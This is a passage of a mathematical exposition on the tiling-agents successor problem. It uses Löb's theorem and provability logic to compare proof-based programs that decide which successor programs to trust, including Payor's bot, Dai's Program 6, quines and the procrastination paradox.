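In the first line, if Program 5 is safe for ten steps, its successor is safe for nine, but the test requires ten. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't apply.

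N shows the difference, because accepting it would not make the condition true. If Program 5 accepted N, Program 5 would lose in two steps, but N loses in one. In fact, PA refutes the condition for N, because it proves that Program 5 likes chocolate and N doesn't.

That one step is essential. Suppose we loosen the test so that a program X accepts Y if PA proves that S(n + 1, X) implies S(n, Y) for all n. Acceptance now implies exactly the condition that PA must prove, so Löb's theorem applies and X accepts every program, as Program 4 does.

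Program 5's test counts steps by links in the chain of successors, however long each program runs. A reader of Slepnev's post thought that Program 5 could wrongly accept a program that first runs Program 5 to completion and then refuses chocolate. This program always takes longer than Program 5 to compute its answer, so it seemed that PA could prove that it doesn't lose in fewer steps than Program 5. But the reader's program refuses chocolate itself, so it loses in one step, and Program 5 rejects it.

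### Different versions of Program 5

Slepnev notes that Program 5 accepts modifications of itself. This is easy to see for a modification that leaves the stored description of Program 5 unchanged and provably gives the same answers. It is less obvious for a version written independently, since each version then compares candidates with itself. Let X and X′ be two such versions, and let E be the sentence "X and X′ accept the same programs". Suppose that PA proves E:

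1. PA also proves that both versions say yes to chocolate, so it proves that S(n, X) and S(n, X′) are equivalent for all n.
2. The two tests then ask for provably equivalent conditions, so X accepts a candidate if and only if X′ does. This is what E states.

This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem it proves E. It therefore also proves that neither version can lose in fewer steps than the other, so the two versions accept each other. Program 5 is thus less sensitive to its exact wording than Program 2 is.

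Program 5 also accepts some programs that PA can't prove to be winners and that work differently from it. These follow from a rule that we will need again below:

**Inclusion rule.** Program 5 accepts Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that Program 5 accepts.

We prove the rule in PA. Suppose S(n + 1, Program 5) holds. Then S(n, Z) holds for every Z that Program 5 accepts, and so for every Z that Y accepts. Since Y also returns yes for chocolate, S(n + 1, Y) holds. The case of zero steps is trivial, so PA proves the condition for all n.

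Program 3, for example, accepts only provable winners, and PA proves that Program 5 accepts all of them. Program 5 therefore accepts Program 3 by the inclusion rule.

Program 3 does not accept Program 5 in return. If PA proved that Program 5 is a winner, it would also prove that Program 5 rejects N, and therefore that a certain sentence has no proof in PA. PA never proves this of any sentence.

### Program 6 compares the successors

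Dai proposed another test to Slepnev by email:

- Program 6 says yes to chocolate. It accepts Y if and only if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that Program 6 accepts.

This resembles Yudkowsky's requirement that a new verifier accept only what the old one accepts, but here the comparison covers the rule for acting.

Program 6 accepts its own copy, because PA easily proves that the copy says yes to chocolate and accepts only what Program 6 accepts. If PA is sound, Program 6 also wins, because any program Y that it accepts says yes to chocolate, and Program 6 accepts all of Y's successors too. The same holds for those successors, and so on down the chain, so no program in the chain refuses chocolate.

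Program 6 accepts Program 2. Program 2 answers yes to chocolate and accepts only itself, so Program 6 accepts it if and only if PA proves that Program 6 accepts it. This is Henkin's case again, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that Program 6 accepts Program 2.

Slepnev left the relation between Programs 5 and 6 as an exercise, and mentioned having found a program that 5 accepts and 6 rejects, but did not reveal it. The exercise has two parts, and we assume in both that PA is sound.

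**Program 5 accepts everything that Program 6 accepts.** Let I be the sentence "Program 5 accepts every program that Program 6 accepts". Suppose that PA proves I, and that Program 6 accepts Y:

1. PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that Program 6 accepts. This is Program 6's definition.
2. PA proves that Y accepts only programs that Program 5 accepts. This follows from line 1 and the supposed proof of I.
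3. Program 5 accepts Y. This is the inclusion rule.

So if PA proves I, then I is true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □I → I, and by Löb's theorem it proves I. PA thus proves that Program 6 accepts only programs that Program 5 accepts. It also proves that Program 6 accepts chocolate, so Program 5 accepts Program 6 by the inclusion rule.

**Program 6 does not accept everything that Program 5 accepts.** We need two programs, V and W, which both ask the oracle whether PA proves a contradiction:

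- V says yes to chocolate only if PA is consistent. It accepts nobody.
- W always says yes to chocolate. It accepts V if PA is consistent, and otherwise it accepts nobody.

PA proves that W is a winner. If PA is inconsistent, W has no successors. If PA is consistent, W's only successor is V, which then says yes to chocolate and has no successors of its own. PA can check both cases without proving which one holds, so Program 5 accepts W.

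Now consider what Program 6 does:

1. Program 6 accepts V if and only if PA proves that V says yes to chocolate, because V accepts nobody. V says yes exactly if Con holds, so PA proves that Program 6 accepts V if and only if □Con.
2. Program 6 accepts W if and only if PA proves that Program 6 accepts every successor of W. The only possible successor is V, and W accepts V exactly if Con holds. PA would therefore have to prove Con → □Con.
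3. Suppose that PA proved Con → □Con. Since PA is sound, this conditional would be true. Con is also true, so □Con would be true, and PA would prove Con. Gödel's second theorem rules this out.

So Program 6 rejects W. It also rejects Program 5, because it would accept Program 5 only if PA proved that Program 6 accepts everything Program 5 accepts, and Program 5 accepts W. Program 6 rejects Program 3 for the same reason, since Program 3 accepts every provable winner, including W.

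The following table shows which candidates each program accepts if PA is sound:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 3 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Program 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Program 5 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Program 6 | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

All the candidates except Program 4 are winners. Programs 3, 5 and 6 reject V, which wins only because PA is consistent, which PA can't prove.

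Program 5 rejects V but accepts W, which then accepts V. Program 5 can therefore hand over to a successor that accepts more than it does. This is reasonable because W consults the oracle and acts on the answer that no contradiction has a proof, and PA can verify that this precaution is enough. Program 6 doesn't allow such a successor, so every program in a chain that starts with Program 6 is one it would have accepted directly.

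Program 6's strictness is an advantage if the agent starts with a flaw. Suppose a programmer mistakenly adds N, which accepts nobody, to the programs that Program 5 accepts. PA can then prove that the altered program loses in two steps. For n of 2 or more, the condition "if S(n, altered program) then S(n, Y)" holds automatically, because its first half is false. Only the case n = 1 remains, so the altered program accepts any Y, even Program 4, if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate, no matter whom Y accepts.

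If the programmer makes the same mistake with Program 6, the damage is limited. Apart from N, the altered program accepts only programs that say yes to chocolate and whose successors it also accepts, so a chain can end in a refusal only if it ends in N. Adding N to Program 3 also does limited damage, because its other successors are still provable winners. Yudkowsky's objection to Dai's first proposal therefore applies to Program 5 too. A guarantee that a successor is no worse than the present agent is useful only if the present agent is good. If it isn't, Program 5's test may accept successors with many more ways to lose.

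## Accepting a successor whose own choices will come with proofs

Programs 5 and 6 avoid the Löbian obstacle by comparing a candidate with the agent that judges it. James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) instead returns to the approach of Program 3, which requires only a proof about the candidate. In Program 3, PA has to prove that the candidate is a winner. In Payor's version, PA has to prove that the candidate likes chocolate and that, whenever the candidate accepts a program, there will be a proof of the same kind about that program.

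### The new definition

Payor first uses "good" for what we have been calling a winner. We keep the word "winner" and use "good" only for Payor's new property:

good(X) holds if and only if X says yes to chocolate and, for every program Y that X accepts, □good(Y).

The new definition refers to itself only inside a box, so it depends on what PA can prove about a formula, and the diagonal lemma supplies a suitable one. We call such a definition a quoted recursion. The simpler rule "X is good if it says yes to chocolate and accepts only good programs" refers to itself without a box, so Payor defines the old property using finite chains instead.

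The new program is defined as follows:

- Payor's bot says yes to chocolate. It accepts Y if and only if PA proves good(Y).

It takes two lines to show that the bot accepts its own copy:

1. The bot is good if and only if it says yes to chocolate and, for every Y, □good(Y) → □good(Y). We get this by putting the bot's acceptance rule into the definition of good.
2. The bot does say yes to chocolate, and the rest is a tautology. PA therefore proves that the bot is good, so the bot accepts its copy.

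For Program 3, the corresponding condition was □W(Y) → W(Y), where W(Y) means that Y is a winner. Löb's theorem prevents PA from proving this for every Y. Payor's definition also puts a box on the right-hand side, so PA no longer has to infer truth from provability.

We make that move ourselves when we show that the bot is safe. Suppose that PA is sound, that X₀ is good, and that X₀, X₁, …, Xₙ is a chain in which each program accepts the next:

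1. X₀ is good by assumption.
2. If Xᵢ is good, then PA proves good(Xᵢ₊₁), because Xᵢ accepts Xᵢ₊₁. Since PA is sound, Xᵢ₊₁ is good.
3. By induction, every program in the chain is good, so every program says yes to chocolate.

Every good program is therefore a winner, and so is Payor's bot. As with Program 5, PA itself can't prove that the bot is a winner. The bot acts on the weaker guarantee that each later choice will come with a proof.

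### From Giles's suggestion to Program 6

Payor credits the idea to Giles, who suggested it 13 years earlier in the discussion of Benja Fallenstein's 2012 post *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, which describes an earlier version of the successor problem. In Fallenstein's game, Professor Quirrell shows the player one computer program per round. The player can take the winnings, self-destruct or double the score. If the player doubles, that round's program makes the player's next move. Doubling corresponds to accepting a successor, and self-destruction to refusing chocolate.

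Giles proposed to call a program p quasi-safe if it meets an endless list of conditions:

- p does not self-destruct at once.
- PA proves that p does not self-destruct after one step.
- PA proves that PA proves that p does not self-destruct after two steps.
- The list continues in the same way, with one more "PA proves" for each step.

Giles expected a theory stronger than PA to prove that quasi-safe programs never self-destruct. Giles also expected a program that accepts provably quasi-safe programs to be quasi-safe itself. This was only a sketch in a comment, and Giles warned of possible off-by-one errors.

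If we take the list literally, the second expectation fails. The condition for one step requires PA to prove, before anyone has named a successor, that nothing p accepts will self-destruct. PA would therefore have to prove that Giles's program rejects a program that always self-destructs. This would mean proving that a certain sentence has no proof, which PA never does. Payor's definition avoids the problem because it requires only a separate proof about each successor that X accepts.

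Fallenstein wondered whether Giles's idea was closely related to a program that Wei Dai had posted in the same discussion. Dai's program doubles down on a candidate if it can prove that the candidate never self-destructs and that the candidate doubles down only where Dai's program would. Dai's program is Program 6 in the setting of Quirrell's game.

For Payor's version, the two ideas turn out to be the same. "PA proves good(Z)" means that Payor's bot accepts Z, so we can rewrite the bot's rule:

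Payor's bot accepts Y if and only if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that Payor's bot accepts.

This is the definition of Program 6 with the name changed. As with two versions of Program 5, by Löb's theorem, PA proves that Payor's bot and Program 6 accept the same programs. The two programs therefore accept each other, and what we proved about Program 6 also holds for Payor's bot. Payor's version adds a property of the candidate that doesn't mention the program judging it.

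### Does the bot accept everything that Program 3 accepts?

Payor states that the new bot accepts the old bot and every program that the old bot accepted. These claims conflict with our finding that Program 6 rejects both Program 3 and the provable winner W.

Payor's proof sketch starts from a program X that PA proves to be a winner. PA then proves that X says yes to chocolate. The sketch applies the proof about X to each particular successor Y and concludes that PA proves Y is a winner. But the proof about X shows only that Y is a winner if X accepts Y, so PA also has to prove that X accepts Y.

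This step fails for W, because PA can't prove that W accepts V. Both "W accepts V" and "V is good" are equivalent to Con, so we get

good(W) ↔ (Con → □Con).

The right-hand side is false if PA is sound, so Payor's bot rejects W, and therefore also Program 3, which accepts W.

The claim holds if we restrict the candidates to programs whose acceptances are provable whenever they happen. Suppose every candidate is an ordinary computer program without an oracle. It may run forever, and it accepts Y only if it halts with the answer yes. An acceptance is then a finite calculation that PA can reproduce, and PA can prove, for all such programs at once, that any acceptance is provable. Program 3 and Payor's bot both have versions of this kind, which search through all proofs and run forever if the one they need does not exist. W has no such version, because it accepts V on the grounds that a certain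 proof does not exist.

Let I be the sentence "for every candidate X, if PA proves that X is a winner, then PA proves that X is good". Suppose that PA proves I and also proves that X is a winner. PA can then reason as follows:

1. X says yes to chocolate, because it is a winner.
2. If X accepts Y, then PA proves that X accepts Y. This is where we need the restriction.
3. If X accepts Y, then PA proves that Y is a winner. This follows from line 2, because PA proves that X is a winner and that winners accept only winners.
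4. If X accepts Y, then PA proves that Y is good. This follows from line 3 and I.
5. X is good. This follows from lines 1 and 4.

So PA proves that X is good, as statement I requires. We have derived I from the assumption that PA proves I, and PA can formalise the derivation. By Löb's theorem, PA proves I.

With this restriction, both of Payor's claims hold. The bot accepts every provable winner, and it accepts Program 3 because PA now proves that Program 3 accepts only provably good programs. Program 3 still rejects the bot, so the bot accepts strictly more programs. Without the restriction, each accepts something the other rejects, since Program 3 accepts W and the bot accepts itself.

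The restriction has to cover the whole chain. A program that likes chocolate and accepts only W needs no oracle and is a provable winner, but its successor W isn't good, so the program isn't good either.

### Payor's explanation in terms of proof length

Payor tentatively explains why the change works. Program 3 looks for a proof of some fixed length that must guarantee that all future proofs, however long, are reliable. Payor suspects that a finite proof can guarantee this only for proofs of limited size, and marks the claim as needing a citation. Under the new test, the fixed-length proof has to show only that whenever a new successor comes along, a proof about it will exist by then. That later proof can be as long as necessary.

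Payor applies the same idea to Löb's theorem. The theorem assumes that one fixed proof establishes □P → P for proofs of P of every length. Payor thinks the theorem works because of this compression, so it should fail given only a series of separate proofs, in which a proof of length k + 1 covers proofs of P of length up to k. Payor admits having no clear explanation for this.

Setting aside Payor's exact limit of k + 1, separate proofs of □ₖP → P for each k are not enough for Löb's theorem. PA has such a proof for every particular k, even if P is false. Either P has a proof of at most k characters, and then PA proves P, or PA can verify that it has none. If these separate proofs were enough, PA would prove every sentence. Critch's bounded version of the theorem likewise requires a single proof that covers all sufficiently large k.

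More generally, an agent should prove that it will have a justification for whatever it does, without fixing its length in advance. Payor hopes that this principle holds broadly, but notes that it may work here only because the successor searches for proofs in the same way as its parent.

### A bot that asks for a proof of a proof

Payor gives an example of a program that the new bot rejects, which we call R. R says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if and only if PA proves that a proof of good(Y) exists (□□good(Y)).

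If PA is sound, R accepts exactly the programs that Payor's bot accepts. When PA proves that a proof exists, there really is one, and when a proof exists, PA can prove that it does. R is therefore a winner, but PA can't prove that R is good:

1. R is good if and only if □□good(Y) → □good(Y) holds for every Y. This follows from the two definitions.
2. PA proves that N, the program that always refuses chocolate, is not good. When Y is N, line 1 therefore requires □□⊥ → □⊥.
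3. If PA proved □□⊥ → □⊥, it would also prove □⊥, by Löb's theorem. But □⊥ is false, so a sound PA doesn't prove it.

Payor concludes that the bot still has no way to trust its own theory, and adds that limited trust would be enough in this case. We can confirm this with a version of R that considers only proofs of up to k characters. There are finitely many such proofs, so PA can list every program that this version accepts. For each such program Y, PA proves that a proof of good(Y) exists. PA therefore proves that the limited version is good, and Payor's bot accepts it. However, this argument requires working out every acceptance in advance, which the Vingean principle was meant to avoid.

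Program 5 accepts R even without a limit. To see why, let Z be a program that accepts nobody and says yes to chocolate if and only if Program 5 accepts Y. Recall that S(n, Y) means that Y can't lose in n or fewer steps. Suppose that S(n + 1, Program 5) holds for some n of at least 1, and that R accepts Y:

1. PA proves that Program 5 accepts Y. PA proves good(Y) to be provable, and it also proves that Program 5 accepts everything that Payor's bot accepts.
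2. Program 5 accepts Z. By line 1, PA proves that Z says yes to chocolate and has no successors, so Z is a provable winner.
3. Z says yes to chocolate, because Program 5 can't lose in two steps. By the definition of Z, Program 5 therefore accepts Y.
4. S(n, Y) holds, because Program 5 accepts Y and can't lose in n + 1 steps.

This is true for every Y that R accepts, so S(n + 1, R) holds. R also can't lose in one step, because it likes chocolate. PA can carry out the whole argument, so it proves that R can't lose in fewer steps than Program 5. Program 5's test lets PA assume that Program 5 hasn't lost yet. In line 3, this assumption supplies the trust in PA's proofs that Payor's bot lacks.

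### How far the method extends

Payor calls the change brittle and specific to the problem. It works because there is a convenient place to add another box, just before the successor starts its own proof search. Allowing any number of boxes might make the test more flexible, but Payor expects this to cause new difficulties. Payor would prefer a theory that tracks proof lengths by itself, perhaps similar to Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism. Payor is also working on models of proof in which Löb's theorem does not hold.

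Yudkowsky raised a broader objection to self-referential solutions in the discussion of *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. The solutions he and Marcello Herreshoff had considered all treated the decision to self-modify differently from other actions. Such an agent might accept a copy of itself as a successor but be unable to justify building the same copy out of transistors. The objection also applies to Payor's bot, because the definition of good explicitly mentions acceptance. The difficulty doesn't arise in the successor problem, though, because accepting a program is the only way to create a successor there.

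A reader of Payor's post asked whether an agent could settle for a high probability of safety. Suppose the chance of something going wrong in generation n is at most εₙ. If these bounds shrink fast enough, the product of the factors 1 − εₙ can stay close to one, and the endless chain is then probably safe. Payor agreed that realistic agents may need probabilities, but asked why they should trust those probabilities on questions of safety. Payor also expects that anything that works with probabilities can eventually be made to work in logic.

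### Goals that someone has to reach

In the successor problem, the agents have to keep something up, and any failure occurs at a definite link in the chain. Suppose now that the goal is to press a button at some point. Each agent either presses the button or builds a successor. We can try to adapt Payor's definition:

done(X) holds if and only if X presses the button, or X builds a successor Y with □done(Y).

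Consider an agent that always builds a copy of itself and never presses the button. Let D be the sentence that this agent is done. The definition gives D ↔ □D, which is Henkin's case, so PA proves D by Löb's theorem. The test therefore certifies the agent and all its copies, although none of them presses the button.

PA has not proved anything false here, because the agent does meet the definition, but the definition no longer guarantees what we want. In the successor problem, a good program has already done its own part by saying yes to chocolate. Here, an agent that counts as done may have passed the whole task to its successor, and soundness guarantees only that the successor is done in the same sense.

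The difference comes down to "and" versus "or". Take any sentence P that describes a goal, and compare two equations:

- **K ↔ (P ∧ □K).** The sentence P ∧ □P satisfies this equation. As with modal agents, PA proves that any two solutions are equivalent, so K always implies P.
- **D ↔ (P ∨ □D).** This implies □D → D, so PA proves D by Löb's theorem, even if P is false.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft on tiling agents also includes a failed attempt to use a disjunctive condition.

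An agent can fall into this trap even if it is prepared to press the button. Suppose that an agent builds its copy if PA proves that the copy is done, and otherwise presses the button:

1. If there is such a proof, the agent builds a copy that is provably done, so the agent is done.
2. If there is no such proof, the agent presses the button, so it is done.
3. PA can check both cases, so it proves that the agent is done. The same holds for its copy, so the agent builds the copy and doesn't press the button.

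Every copy does the same. This is a version of the procrastination paradox. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the paradox for an agent that wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. The agent reasons that if it waits, then in the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. So waiting seems fine now and in every later step.

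In the formal version, the agent presses the button by default. It does something else only if it can prove that the alternative has at least as much expected utility. Pressing is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the agent achieves from the next step onwards. If the agent's theory could prove its own theorems true, it would prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing, and the agent would wait forever. But a theory that proves its own theorems true is inconsistent.

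If the agent uses ZFC, which we assume to be consistent, it cannot obtain this proof, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. Our adapted definition brings it back, even though PA is sound, because it accepts a proof that the copy is done instead of a proof that the button will be pressed.

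Giving up strict proofs does not necessarily help. Christiano and colleagues designed a system that uses probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox affects this system in almost the same form.

A deadline does help. Let done₀(X) mean that X presses the button. For each m, let doneₘ₊₁(X) mean that X presses the button or builds a successor Y with □doneₘ(Y). If PA is sound and doneₘ(X) holds, then X or one of its next m successors presses the button. For the agent that only builds copies of itself, doneₘ is equivalent to a false sentence with m boxes in front of it, which a sound PA can't prove. But someone has to choose the deadline in advance, and each agent has to know how many steps are left.

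Another option is discounting, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes, so waiting to press the button is no longer as good as pressing it now. Fallenstein and Soares use discounting to turn a comparison between two infinite sums of utility into a claim about finite sums. For every pair of times T and T′, the new action's utility up to T, plus the most it could still gain afterwards, must be at least the default action's utility up to T′. If the utilities and discount factors are computable rational numbers, each such comparison is a finite calculation. Fallenstein's infinite sequence of sound theories covers claims of this form, since each theory proves that the next one is right about them. An agent using these theories can therefore justify any number of rewrites.

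## When the choice of fixed point decides who is trusted

Payor's bot accepts a program if PA proves that the program is good, and the equation defining "good" has goodness on both sides. A commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* objected that such equations typically have infinitely many solutions, or fixed points. Two programmers could therefore choose different solutions, and each bot would accept copies of itself but usually reject the other, which would make the proposal no better than quining in this respect. Payor answered that the definition refers to itself only inside a box, the symbol for provability. The commenter then withdrew the objection, because by Löb's theorem all solutions are provably equivalent, so the bots accept each other.

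The withdrawal was correct, but the objection does apply to some close relatives of Payor's definition.

### Why all solutions of Payor's equation agree

Let G and H be two formulas that satisfy Payor's definition of goodness. For every program X, PA then proves:

- G(X) if and only if X says yes to chocolate and □G(Y) holds for every Y that X accepts.
- H(X) if and only if X says yes to chocolate and □H(Y) holds for every Y that X accepts.

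PA proves each of these for all X at once. Let E be the sentence "for every X, G(X) ↔ H(X)", and suppose that PA proves E:

1. For every Y, PA proves G(Y) ↔ H(Y). These are special cases of E.
2. For every Y, □G(Y) ↔ □H(Y). By the chaining rule, a proof of either one gives a proof of the other.
3. The right-hand sides of the two definitions therefore agree, so G(X) ↔ H(X) for every X. This is E.

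PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem it proves E.

Suppose one bot accepts Y if PA proves G(Y), and another accepts Y if PA proves H(Y). Since PA proves E, it also proves line 2, so the bots accept the same programs. PA can also prove that the H bot satisfies G, because the H bot says yes to chocolate and, whenever it accepts a program Y, there is a proof of H(Y) and therefore one of G(Y). So the G bot accepts the H bot, and the H bot accepts the G bot for the same reason.

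The argument requires PA to prove the two equations, and their truth is not enough. For example, 0 = 1 satisfies Henkin's equation H ↔ □H, because 0 = 1 is false and has no proof in PA. But PA can't prove this equivalence, since that would amount to proving Con.

As we saw, the acceptance rules of Payor's bot and Program 6 differ only in name, so the two programs are also based on solutions of the same equation. The program that Wei Dai proposed in 2017 in response to *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* therefore accepts the same programs as Payor's bot of 2025.

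Differently written versions of Program 5 also accept each other, because Program 5's rule refers to its own acceptances only inside a box, which makes the solution to its equation unique. Programs 5 and 6 satisfy different equations, so this uniqueness doesn't force them to agree, and they disagree about the provable winner W.

### The general theorem and definitions with quantifiers

As we saw for modal agents, uniqueness holds for every equation x ↔ φ(x) in which x occurs only inside boxes. Visser and Litak (2024), in *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb*, credit this theorem to Dick de Jongh, Giovanni Sambin and Claudio Bernardi, who proved it independently in the 1970s. De Jongh and Sambin also showed how to write the solution without any self-reference. Blanck (2006), in *On Rosser sentences and proof predicates*, gives three examples:

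- Gödel's sentence, G ↔ ¬□G, is equivalent to Con.
- Henkin's sentence, H ↔ □H, is equivalent to 0 = 0.
- The sentence from Löb's proof, S ↔ (□S → P), is equivalent to □P → P.

Uniqueness also implies Löb's theorem. Visser and Litak prove this for a constructive logic with a stronger form of Löb's principle, and their argument also works for PA. Suppose that PA proves □P → P, and consider the equation x ↔ (P ∨ □x):

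1. 0 = 0 is a solution, because PA proves both 0 = 0 and □(0 = 0).
2. P is a solution, because the assumption makes P ∨ □P equivalent to P.
3. If solutions are unique, P is equivalent to 0 = 0, so PA proves P.

We should therefore expect uniqueness to fail for notions of proof that don't obey Löb's theorem.

The general theorem covers formulas built from "and", "or", "not" and boxes, but Payor's equation also contains the quantifier "for every Y". Montagna (1984), in *The Predicate Modal Logic of Provability*, found that many useful properties of provability logic disappear when we add quantifiers. One of them is the explicit solution. Iwata and Kurahashi (2019), in *Fixed-point properties for predicate modal logics*, describe a simple counterexample by Craig Smoryński:

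x ↔ for every u, □(x → P(u)).

The method of levels that we used for modal agents shows what goes wrong. Suppose that at level n, u ranges over the numbers from n upwards, and P(u) is false only for u = n + 1:

1. At level 0, every boxed sentence counts as true, so x is true.
2. At level 1, x is false. At level 0, x was true but P(1) was false, so the condition fails for u = 1.
3. At level 2, x is true again. The number 1 is no longer in the range of u, and x was false at level 1.

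The value of x keeps alternating. But any sentence built from P alone is either always true or always false from some level onwards, so none can be a solution. If the number of levels is limited in advance, an explicit solution exists again, and Iwata and Kurahashi give an algorithm for finding it.

Iwata and Kurahashi prove that fixed points are still unique in a stronger system of provability logic with quantifiers. For Payor's equation, the diagonal lemma gives a solution in PA, and our proof of E shows that all solutions are equivalent.

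*Fixed points in abstract provability structures* (Kumasaka and Kurahashi, 2026) examines how much of this depends on ordinary logic. It keeps only the relation "follows from" and two operations, "is provable" and "is refutable". It describes one such structure with four elements, two of which are different solutions of "x is equivalent to the refutability of x". In this structure, unlike in all ordinary theories, a provable sentence does not always follow from every sentence.

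If we require this property, a single solution of that equation guarantees a unique solution for every equation whose right-hand side applies the two operations to x one after another and uses refutability at least once. The guarantee doesn't cover Henkin's equation, which uses only provability.

### Quines form separate groups

The uniqueness proof fails for Program 2, which compares source code. Let 2a and 2b again be two versions of it that differ only in a comment, and let E now be the sentence "2a and 2b accept the same programs". In the earlier proof, we could replace G(Y) with H(Y) inside a box because they were provably equivalent. We can't do the same inside a text comparison, since two programs can provably behave alike and still have different texts.

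PA refutes E, because 2a accepts 2a and 2b doesn't. So if PA is consistent, E has no proof, and □E → E is true. But PA can't prove □E → E, because it would then also prove that E has no proof.

Putting the text comparison inside a box doesn't help. Suppose a program accepts Y if PA proves that the two programs have the same text. It still accepts only exact copies of itself, because PA can settle every comparison of two texts. The uniqueness proof works only if we can replace the property we are defining with a provably equivalent one in the statement inside the box.

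Proof-based agents do accept quines. As we saw, Program 5 accepts every provable winner, including 2a and 2b, and Program 6 accepts them too, so Payor's bot does as well. The quines reject both agents, whose texts differ from their own:

| | 2a | 2b | Payor's bot | Program 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | yes | no | no | no |
| 2b | no | yes | no | no |
| Payor's bot | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Program 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

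Each row shows which candidates the program accepts. If Program 5 hands over to 2a, every later program in the chain is a copy of 2a. The chain never reaches a refusal, but it can never again include an improved program.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, FairBot defects against the quining agent CliqueBot. Their texts differ, so PA proves that CliqueBot defects against FairBot, and FairBot finds no proof of cooperation. FairBot's choice depends on how its opponent treats it, while an agent choosing a successor only needs the successor to be safe.

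### Definitions that refer to themselves without a box

The commenter's objection would be correct if we removed the box from Payor's definition:

X is good if and only if X says yes to chocolate and accepts only good programs.

For 2a, this reduces to "2a is good if and only if 2a is good", so the definition allows either answer. *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics* (Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye, 2023) discusses a similar problem with sentences that state their own truth. Arithmetic can define truth for sentences of limited complexity, and every such sentence is equivalent to the statement that it is true. Both 0 = 0 and 0 = 1 are therefore fixed points of this truth predicate.

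The definition without a box has many solutions. If we call more programs good, the right-hand side stays true of every program it was already true of, and may become true of others. A theorem by Alfred Tarski, which *Fixed Point Discussion* explains, therefore guarantees a largest and a smallest solution.

To find the largest solution, we start with all programs and remove those that refuse chocolate. We then remove every program that accepts a removed program, and repeat this step. After n rounds, the remaining programs are those that can't lose in n or fewer steps. The programs that remain after every finite round are the winners, and they form the largest solution. This solution includes 2a because no round removes it.

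To find the smallest solution, we start with an empty list and add the programs that say yes to chocolate and accept nobody. We then add the programs that say yes to chocolate and accept only programs already on the list. We repeat this step, and may have to continue beyond all finite rounds. We never add 2a, since we would first have to add its successor, which is 2a itself. More generally, the smallest solution contains exactly those winners from which every chain ends.

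Payor's original definition, which requires every finite chain to end in a yes to chocolate, picks the largest solution. *Working through a small tiling result* calls the intended notion "coinductive" because goodness has to last however far we follow the chain. The smallest solution excludes every program that accepts its own copy, so it would make tiling impossible by definition. No formula of arithmetic can express the smallest solution, because such a formula would let us define the set of computable trees with an infinite branch, which is too complex to define in arithmetic.

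There are also solutions in between. One of them includes 2a and excludes 2b, while another does the reverse. We can make a separate choice for each of the infinitely many versions of Program 2, and then add the programs that these choices force us to call good. If two programmers choose differently, they will disagree about which quines to trust, and they can't use the definition to determine who is right.

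The largest solution is not always the one we want. In the button example, we can call an agent done if it presses the button or builds a successor that is done. The smallest solution contains the agents whose chain of successors eventually leads to a press. The largest also contains an agent that builds copies of itself forever without ever pressing the button.

If the definition contains a box, there is no choice of fixed point to make. The endless chain then counts as a success for both goals by Löb's theorem, which is right for the chocolate goal but wrong for the button goal.

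A definition may also refer to itself both inside and outside boxes. Visser and Litak study this case in their constructive logic, where every statement implies its own provability. There, the definition still has a largest solution if every reference outside a box is positive, meaning roughly that the truth of the defined sentence makes the right-hand side easier to satisfy. We get this solution by replacing the defined sentence on the right-hand side with a trivially true one such as 0 = 0.

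### Agents that use different theories

Our proof that all versions of Payor's bot accept each other assumed that they all search for proofs in PA. Now suppose a second bot uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom Con. Let □₁ stand for provability in PA+1, and let good₁ be "good" with □₁ in place of □. The PA+1 bot accepts Y if and only if PA+1 proves good₁(Y).

**The PA+1 bot accepts the PA bot.** Let I be the sentence "every program that is good is also good₁". Suppose that PA proves I, and that X is good:

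1. X says yes to chocolate, and □good(Y) holds for every Y that X accepts. This is the definition of good.
2. □good₁(Y) holds for every such Y, because PA proves I.
3. □₁good₁(Y) holds for every such Y, because PA+1 proves everything that PA proves.
4. X is good₁. This follows from lines 1 and 3.

So PA proves □I → I, and by Löb's theorem it proves I. Since PA also proves that the PA bot is good, it proves that this bot is good₁. The PA+1 bot therefore accepts it.

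**The PA bot rejects the PA+1 bot.** Recall that V accepts nobody and says yes to chocolate only if PA is consistent. V is therefore good if and only if Con holds, and the same is true of good₁:

1. The PA+1 bot accepts V, because Con is one of its axioms.
2. The PA+1 bot is therefore good only if PA proves that V is good. This would mean that □Con is true.
3. □Con is false if PA is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem. The PA+1 bot is therefore not good, and a sound PA can't prove that it is.

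The PA+1 bot is still a winner if PA is sound. It also accepts a copy of itself, so its successors, unlike Program 3's, don't have to use weaker theories. Two FairBots that use different theories can cooperate because each theory only has to prove that the two programs cooperate. A proof about a successor has to cover every program the successor might accept.

Program 5 behaves differently here. Let Program 5⁺ be a version of it that uses PA+1. Program 5 accepts Program 5⁺, even though 5⁺ accepts V and Program 5 doesn't. To prove this, let K be the sentence "Program 5⁺ can't lose in fewer steps than Program 5". Suppose that PA proves K, that Program 5 can't lose in n + 1 or fewer steps for some n of at least 1, and that Program 5⁺ accepts Y:

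1. PA is consistent. Otherwise, Program 5 would accept N, which always refuses chocolate, and lose in two steps.
2. PA proves that, if Con holds, Y can't lose in fewer steps than Program 5. This follows from the acceptance rule of Program 5⁺ and the proof of K.
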